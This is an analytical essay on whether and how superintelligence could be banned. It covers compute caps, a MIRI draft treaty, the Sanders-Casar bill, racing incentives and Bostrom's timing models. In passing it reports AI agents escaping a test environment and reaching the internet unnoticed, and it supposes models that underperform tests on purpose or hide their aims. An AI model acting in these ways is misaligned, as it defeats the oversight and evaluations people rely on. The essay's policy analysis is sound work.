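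The record of past inventions is also biased, because nobody can look back on one that killed everyone. People will always find that humanity has survived its technology, whether it was safe or they were lucky. Still, if inventions had often come close to ending humanity, history would probably include a few that killed half of it, and there are none. Accelerationists can fairly conclude that ordinary inventions don't come close to ending humanity, but this record can't tell them much about the first invention able to outwit the people trying to stop it.

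In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) of Mechanize answer that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from its failures before any of them is fatal. They describe a middle stage in which an AI would be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to conquer anyone. They add that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But recursive self-improvement could make the middle stage very short, which would leave developers little time to learn.

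Narayanan and Kapoor instead call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then effectively ruled out an impact.

The comparison is useful, but it doesn't favour pressing ahead. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer. AI developers don't know when the danger would arrive, and the most informative test would be to build a superintelligence. If an asteroid had a 2% chance of killing everyone, and people could hold it in place while astronomers studied it, few would object to holding it there.

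### Defending against something cleverer

Resilience works best against people who misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have the advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have mainly helped defenders. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, and the two companies then repaired the flaws, which is roughly how resilience should work.

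Layered defences give less protection against a much more capable attacker. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent defences. If each stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in 100,000 gets through, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. If a more capable attacker can beat each defence half the time, one attempt in 32 gets through, and that chance rises to 96%. Real defences might do worse, because an attacker that beats one may have learned how to beat the next, or they might do better, because defenders can react to a failed attempt.

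The best reply is that defenders would have their own AI and could examine the inside of a suspect system. This works if their AI is about as capable as the attacker and reliably on their side. But a lab's newest model exists inside the lab before outside defenders have anything to match it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of their measures, such as releasing open models and having several competing regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

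Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that only a "good" superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. That may well be true, but developers would first have to know how to make a good one, and until they do, the argument supports waiting as much as hurrying.

Sceptics who think nobody is about to build superintelligence can still object to a ban on it. The ban would require inspectors and licences even if superintelligence never arrived, and officials would have to guess which ordinary research might lead to it. The broad definition in the Sanders-Casar bill suggests that this worry is reasonable. It should count less against a ban if the law can define narrowly what it forbids.

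## Whether a line short of superintelligence can be drawn and held

A law can ban AI systems based on their abilities, the amount of computing used to train them, or the kind of research that produced them. People fear the abilities, but nobody can measure them before a system exists. Compute is easy to measure in advance but only loosely related to danger. Limits on research would slow the discovery of ways around a compute limit, but governments would have to police what scientists work on. Any of these limits would have to keep working despite better algorithms, secret projects and rival states that might gain by crossing it.

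### Drawing the line by ability

Sanders and Casar seem to have raised the threshold for superintelligence between the summary of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, published on 3 September, and the text they introduced on 23 September. The summary covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, along with any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes it as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability.

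The best models on sale in December 2026 probably meet the September 3 wording. They match experts at physics calculations and many programming tasks. Whether they meet the later wording depends on which people the law compares them with. They arguably beat an average adult at most work done in writing, but they don't beat the best expert in most fields.

Existing models could also violate another clause of the bill. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed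 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the sponsors have conceded that today's models qualify. They claimed in their press release that current models can hack into computers, which is another of the six traits, and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Reason is right about the wording. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to the use of AI in research, so it would be hard to argue in court that current models don't "greatly" accelerate that research. The deception criterion is even easier to meet, since any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has the capacity to deceive.

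Read literally, the clause would take nearly every general-purpose model off the market. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is excited about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' summary also asks the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect developers to remove those capabilities from existing models and keep selling the models. This would be difficult, since many dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws, are also useful.

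The vagueness matters more because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A better law might forbid systems that speed up AI research by more than a stated factor in agreed tests. The factor would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but engineers would know whether their system exceeded it.

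Even a precise test for superintelligence would detect it only after somebody had built it, because developers can test a system's abilities only after training at least part of it. A model might also do badly on the test on purpose. Developers don't always know what their systems are doing, either. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found their own way onto the internet, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Lawmakers who define the limit by ability would therefore have to set it well below the level they fear and make developers test often during training. The Sanders-Casar bill would also make companies submit plans before development starts, but at that stage officials could only guess what the finished system would be able to do.

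### Drawing the line by compute

Compute limits avoid the timing problem because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before starting it. The strictest proposal comes from four researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades. Its limits are far below those in the Sanders-Casar bill or Anthony Aguirre's plan for tool AI:

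| Proposal | Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Below 10²² | No restriction |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Sanders and Casar | 10²⁵ or more | Paused until a new department sets rules, then open to companies with a federal charter |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ | Prohibited |

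Aguirre's cap would allow a trillion-parameter network trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause it, and the MIRI draft would forbid it because its training used 120 times as many operations as the draft permits.

The prohibitions set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to set the limit too low. Their limit is below the compute used to train two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. The MIRI draft would therefore stop AI roughly where it stood when the treaty took effect, however far that was from superintelligence.

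The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. With so low a limit, somebody could secretly train a small model on a legal cluster but would need years to train a forbidden one. On the same assumption, Aguirre's second cap, 10²⁰ operations a second, would permit a system of about 100,000 of these chips.

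Governments would check compliance roughly like this:

1. Police and intelligence agencies find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the small number of companies able to make them.
3. Owners move large groups of chips to monitored facilities.
4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
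5. For training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors also check that developers use only approved methods.

It would be much easier to skip the first step and register only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The United States and China would also each assume that the other was hiding some.

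This plan is plausible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But once trained, a model can often do better if it spends longer on each answer, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. A limit on training compute restricts neither, which is presumably why Aguirre added a limit on operations per second.

### Drawing the line by research

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Amodei's waiting period for new models is a more precise rule, but it would only delay recursive self-improvement.

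The MIRI draft goes further than either. It would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or would make cheating easier, but exempt work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on secret work. Governments have some experience with this from restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

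AI research is harder to recognise than nuclear weapons research. Building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium, but an AI researcher needs a computer and looks much like any other programmer. Permitted research can also help forbidden research, since a more efficient way to train a model of proteins might also work for a chatbot. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI, but they think a halt would fail without them.

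Their 2025 plan also depends on halting AI before it can automate AI research. After that point, they warned, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be much more intrusive. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research, part of the opportunity to stop early has already gone. Counting qualified researchers also becomes less useful once a less skilled person can have a model do much of the work. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need stricter rules than the 2025 draft to achieve the same thing.

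### How near the line is

A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) within ten months and a year of it (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years.

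These are largely software tasks, the longest ones have answers that a program can check, and a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. So we can't infer from time horizons when AI will be better than people at everything. They are more informative about recursive self-improvement, because much of AI research consists of writing and testing software.

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to compute and data suggest that the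 decline should have slowed. Better training methods would explain this more easily than bigger training runs would, and better methods weaken a compute cap. Still, the data come from one company and one kind of text, and a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability.

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in response to evidence of faster research. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Before this update, even the author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

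Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the evidence of acceleration appeared, and slow progress in a single occupation is enough to push the date back. Even so, a gap of more than twenty years is a reason for caution about relying on either forecast.

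If the AI Futures Project is right, governments would need a working line next year, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty and locate the world's chips. But if the panel is right, a cap as low as 10²⁴ would forbid decades of useful and fairly safe AI. A legislator who takes both views seriously might start by registering chips and admitting inspectors, which would make a later halt possible without ordering one now. Scher and colleagues propose a similar staged version of their treaty that begins with transparency.

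### How better algorithms erode a cap

Suppose that training a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and that governments cap training at 10²⁴. The first number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The cap seems to leave a thousandfold safety margin, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has been falling to a third each year. The table shows this rate and a slower one, in which the requirement halves each year:

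| Years after the cap | Operations needed, halving each year | Operations needed, falling to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² |

With halving, anyone could legally train the superintelligence after ten years. At the faster rate, it would take a little over six.

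Regulators could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. If the limit halves each year, 16 chips become eight after one year and one after four. At the faster rate, the limit falls below a single chip within three years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, which is their main reason for restricting research.

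Progress also comes in sudden jumps that the yearly averages hide. One estimate is that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2. A regulator who had planned for steady progress would have lost nearly two years of safety margin as a result.

A compute cap might somewhat slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, even without limits on research. Many methods that work on small models work less well on large ones, and researchers who can't run large experiments will take longer to find out which methods scale. But a compute cap alone should be expected only to delay superintelligence by some years. The length of the delay depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which, on the recent evidence, may have risen.

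### Hidden projects, copied models and smuggled chips

Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in one year would take about 32,000 chips, if each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Hiding that many chips, along with their power supply and the engineers, would be very hard for a company and hard even for a government. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, then after five years an equally capable model would take only about 130 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Verification would therefore be most reliable at the start of a halt and become less reliable over time, unless the research limits slowed this progress.

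Some chips are already unaccounted for. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). This shows how easily controls can be evaded when the receiving country does not want to enforce them. A treaty that included China would put inspectors in both the exporting and receiving countries, but they would start with incomplete records.

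Open-weight models are a harder problem because nobody can recall them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A ban can't realistically set the limit below what people have already downloaded, so each powerful release raises the lowest limit governments could set. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says the gaps in Britain's rules include safeguards for irreversible releases and the power to stop a dangerous system. A law capping training compute would also have to count the compute used to train the original model. Otherwise a developer could download a powerful model, train it a little more and stay under the cap.

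Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, also lets developers get more ability from less compute. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

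Distillation should be less of a threat to a worldwide halt than to an American lead. A student model learns mainly what its teacher can do, so distillation wouldn't get a developer far past the strongest existing model. But it could bring many more developers up to the line, and each of them might then try to cross it.

### Overhang

If a halt applies only to training, the capacity for larger training runs keeps growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and algorithms became three times as efficient every year. After three years, the largest possible training run would have 216 times as much effective compute as when the halt began (8 × 27). Anyone who broke the halt could make a large jump in capability, and the temptation to do so would grow each year.

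The jump would take AI no further than it would have gone by that date without a pause, but it would remove the time between generations, when researchers find faults and society adjusts. This loss matters because learning from weaker models is the optimists' main hope for safety. People sometimes argue that the jump makes a pause more dangerous than no pause, but whether the loss outweighs the benefit of the extra years depends on what people do with them.

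Governments can shrink the overhang by limiting chips and research as well as training. The MIRI draft treaty limits research but lets existing chips keep running so that people can still use today's AI. Scher and colleagues admit that keeping the chips running shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a superintelligence once it decided to ignore the treaty. They think breakout might take a decade or more if governments instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them.

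It is hard to stop short of superintelligence and keep the benefits of existing AI, because the data centres that would run existing AI for hospitals and firms could also train the forbidden system. Chips that could run models but not train them would largely solve the problem. The MIRI draft proposes that governments develop tamper-resistant controls of this kind, though it describes the technology as at an early stage.

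### Stopping alone

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might take a couple of years. Raschka's figure of three months suggests that an American halt would now gain even less time. These are times to reach the current frontier, and superintelligence would take longer.

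Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, likes much of the Sanders-Casar bill but opposes it because its ban would be both permanent and unilateral. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and he wants a federal AI agency. Casar has acknowledged similar objections to acting without an international agreement, and the bill would direct a new department to seek one. The bill has little chance of passing the present Congress.

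The British government makes a similar argument against an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government thinks blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available, or if somebody built it, elsewhere. More than 70 MPs and peers also asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence introduced by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

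This argument is stronger for Britain than for the United States, where most of the leading developers are. An American halt would at least stop those developers, while a British ban would mostly matter as an example to other countries and as a law already in place if a treaty followed.

### When self-interest favours a halt

Critics of a treaty often assume that no country will stop because each would gain by cheating. Roussel and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple mathematical model. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, which would reduce each country's payoff by *C*.

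Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. With the least uncertainty about the technology that Roussel and colleagues consider, a state that races wins about 82% of the time against one that pauses. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 if it had paused too. The table gives one state's payoffs for three values of *C*, when the winner takes everything:

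| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 1, both states race even though both would be better off if they paused, which is the trap the critics describe. Once *C* exceeds about 1.6, a state does better by pausing as long as its rival pauses. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even if the rival races, because the risk the state would add by racing does more harm than falling behind.

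Between those values, each state wants to stop if the other does but will race if it suspects the other of racing. Inspections are most useful here because they can give each state evidence of what its rival is doing. Sharing the benefits of AI would also help, by lowering *W*. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A large lead gives the leading state more reason to pause than its rival has. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the rival will keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America leads China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the United States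 has less to gain from racing than China does, and China may be harder to persuade to stop.

Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good, so pausing seems an easy decision under the model. Yet neither government has paused, perhaps because officials think of a loss of control as something like a very expensive cyberattack, or because they don't believe the risk is 15%. If they put the risk at 1% but expected racing to bring the same speed advantage, the thresholds would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. Under Roussel and colleagues' own assumptions, the lower threshold would rise less and the higher one would fall, because their model ties the speed gained by racing to the risk taken. That link is questionable, since a state might gain a lot of speed from extra chips without taking more risk.

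The model also assumes that pausing makes superintelligence perfectly safe and that one of the states still gets it in the end. It therefore supports a temporary or conditional halt much better than a permanent ban, under which nobody would ever get superintelligence. The model has only two states, which choose once and can't inspect each other.

Roussel and colleagues, who include two people from FLI, argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite public letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. This evidence is less encouraging than it looks, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected international control of AI this September. The model does establish that racing isn't always the selfish choice. Changing what leaders believe about the danger could help a treaty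 as much as changing how much they trust each other.

### The dangers of enforcement

To enforce MIRI's draft agreement, governments would gather the world's AI chips into monitored sites, approve training runs and keep track of researchers. An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A government could misuse all of these powers, and a halt might leave them in place for decades. Vitalik Buterin fears this kind of concentration of power.

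Scher and colleagues accept the danger but think continuing toward superintelligence would be worse. They argue that if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict some nuclear publications and conduct extensive surveillance. In their view, narrow mandates, openness and control by several countries would reduce abuse.

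The comparison is a good answer to someone who wants to race, but a weaker one to someone who wants audits and legal liability, which would also restrain companies but wouldn't put every large group of chips under international supervision. It is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's other views, because MIRI doesn't expect a superintelligence to obey anybody. The argument should be most persuasive to people who think alignment is fairly easy, because if they are right, whoever wins the race would have an obedient superintelligence.

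Enforcement could also start a war. Under the MIRI draft, members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the project in other ways, which might include sabotaging or bombing a data centre. From outside, a data centre training a legal weather model looks much like one training a forbidden AI, so a country might attack by mistake. A threat of force might deter a small state, but it would be far less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. An agreement between those two would therefore last only while both preferred it to a race.

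Supporters reply that racing is dangerous too. A government that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage might strike first, with no treaty to restrain it and no inspectors to correct it if it was wrong. Under a halt, good verification would make war less likely, because countries would have less reason to attack suspicious sites if they could inspect them.

Both countries would have to let inspectors into places they would rather keep private, and Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a much smaller agreement with China, on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would show, before anyone's safety depends on inspections, whether either government will open its data centres to them.

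## What a delay costs in lives and buys in safety

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could promptly prevent almost all of those deaths, a treaty that delayed it by a year would lead to about 62 million preventable deaths. Even the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period would lead to about 21 million. These are upper limits, since new treatments would need trials and take time to reach people. But they are large enough that supporters of a halt need to address them.

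They answer that a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. Sixty-two million people are about 0.75% of the world's population, so even at the upper limit, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate about AI risk, has analysed this trade-off most fully. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks which launch date would be best for people alive today.

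### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies sometimes make. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient will probably live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gains many years of better health. Unlike someone who can refuse to play Russian roulette, the patient has no safe option. Bostrom argues that humanity doesn't have one either, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something.

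His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence with the right aims would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

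(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%.

Most of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence improved medicine but didn't stop ageing, and so added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still far above the risk any regulator would accept from a power station or an aircraft.

The 97% is a fact about average lifespans under these assumptions. Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone should accept such a risk, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. The surgery analogy also leaves out some of what makes surgery acceptable. A heart patient chooses the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on billions of people who had never agreed to it. A surgeon can also usually say how earlier patients fared, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before.

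### When to operate

Delaying the launch of superintelligence may be worthwhile, just as a patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom uses three rates to work out how long to wait. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *k*. If *k* = 0.105, the risk falls by a tenth of its current value every year.

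Suppose the risk is now *p*, and consider waiting slightly longer. Per year of waiting:

- Safety research lowers the risk by *kp*, and each person who survives the launch can expect 1/*m*₁ years of life, so this gains *kp*/*m*₁ years.
- People also get to live through the year itself. They lose nothing at the other end, because life after the launch is equally long whenever it begins.
- A fraction *m*₀ of people die before the launch, and each of them loses the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years they could have expected from it.

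Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss. They are equal when *kp* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.105, *p*\* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, which matches Bostrom's table of waiting times. In the model, waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch.

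The table below shows the risk at which to launch and some of Bostrom's waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
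| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits in the last two columns come from slow or moderate safety progress. If safety research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for no benefit. If it is very fast, the risk is soon so low that there is little left to wait for. A long wait makes sense only when research steadily lowers a high risk but takes many years to do it. (Bostrom's full table has one slip, which a reader found by recomputing it for the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

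However, the model greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, when most people are fairly young and won't die for decades. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real rate of about 0.75%, the formula's threshold for launching is a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The wait then rises from 9 years to about 20 for a starting risk of 50%, and from 8 months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%. The true waits would be a little shorter, because the people alive today would age in the meantime and die at a higher rate. Even so, this correction alone turns several of Bostrom's short delays into long ones, without any change to his ethics.

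### Discounting and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom therefore also tries a discount rate of 3%, so that each year counts about 3% less than the one before it. At that rate, 1,400 years of life count as only about 33, and 40 years as about 18. The risk below which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

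A better life after the launch would raise the threshold again, to 72% if each year were twice as good as a year now.

Bostrom also notes that few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double the time they have left. To allow for this, he makes each extra year worth less than the last, using a typical estimate from health economics. This is fairly mild caution, since it implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of dying today to double the rest of their life (after discounting). If most people would refuse that bet, the waits should be longer than he calculates.

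A starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 8.4 years when the calculation includes discounting, a doubled quality of life and this degree of caution. The launch then has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

### Pausing with the finished system in hand

In the models so far, safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the dangerous system itself and get its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today, and the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

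If the risk starts at 50% in this scenario, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 26%, and further safety progress is too slow to justify the deaths that a longer delay would cause. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then being ready to pause before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." When he lets decision-makers also choose when AGI arrives, they often do best by hurrying. For example, if AGI would be ten years away without any intervention and the starting risk is 20%, the best launch date in one scenario is 8.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been.

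This is nearly the opposite of stopping short of superintelligence. A ban that took effect before AGI would keep researchers in the slow phase, working on systems that might not resemble the dangerous one. Supporters of a ban can reply that some of the fast progress may be available now, since Amodei thinks today's models already give alignment researchers plenty to study. They can also reply that Bostrom models a finished but unreleased AGI as perfectly safe to keep in a laboratory, which is hard to believe after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July. If an AGI could escape during the pause, it would be better to pause before building it.

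Bostrom also considers a version with safety tests, in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. A pass makes the lower figure about 82% likely, and a fail makes the higher one about 89% likely. But if the two possibilities are 10% and 20%, a pass raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to about 53%.

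Good test results allow an earlier launch, and bad ones delay it. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The improvement is small partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are crude. His assumptions are optimistic in one respect, though, because an AI hiding its aims might pass every test.

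### If existing AI saved lives

Delaying superintelligence loses lives only because people die in the meantime. If AI short of superintelligence reduced the death rate, a halt would lose fewer lives. This matters for any proposal to stop AI development while keeping the AI that exists.

The basic formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years with Bostrom's original death rate, a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. If existing AI halved the death rate, the launch threshold would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait would rise to about 15 years. Fewer people would die during those 15 years than during the original 9.4. If existing AI cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait would be about 32 years.

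Bostrom tests an extreme case in his fuller model, which includes discounting, caution and the phases of safety progress. He supposes that once AGI exists, the death rate falls to 1/1,400 before anyone deploys it widely. Superintelligence would then make life better but no longer. These are the best pauses when AGI is available today:

| Starting risk | Today's death rate, 3% discounting | Much lower death rate, 3% discounting | Much lower death rate, 1.5% discounting |
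|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

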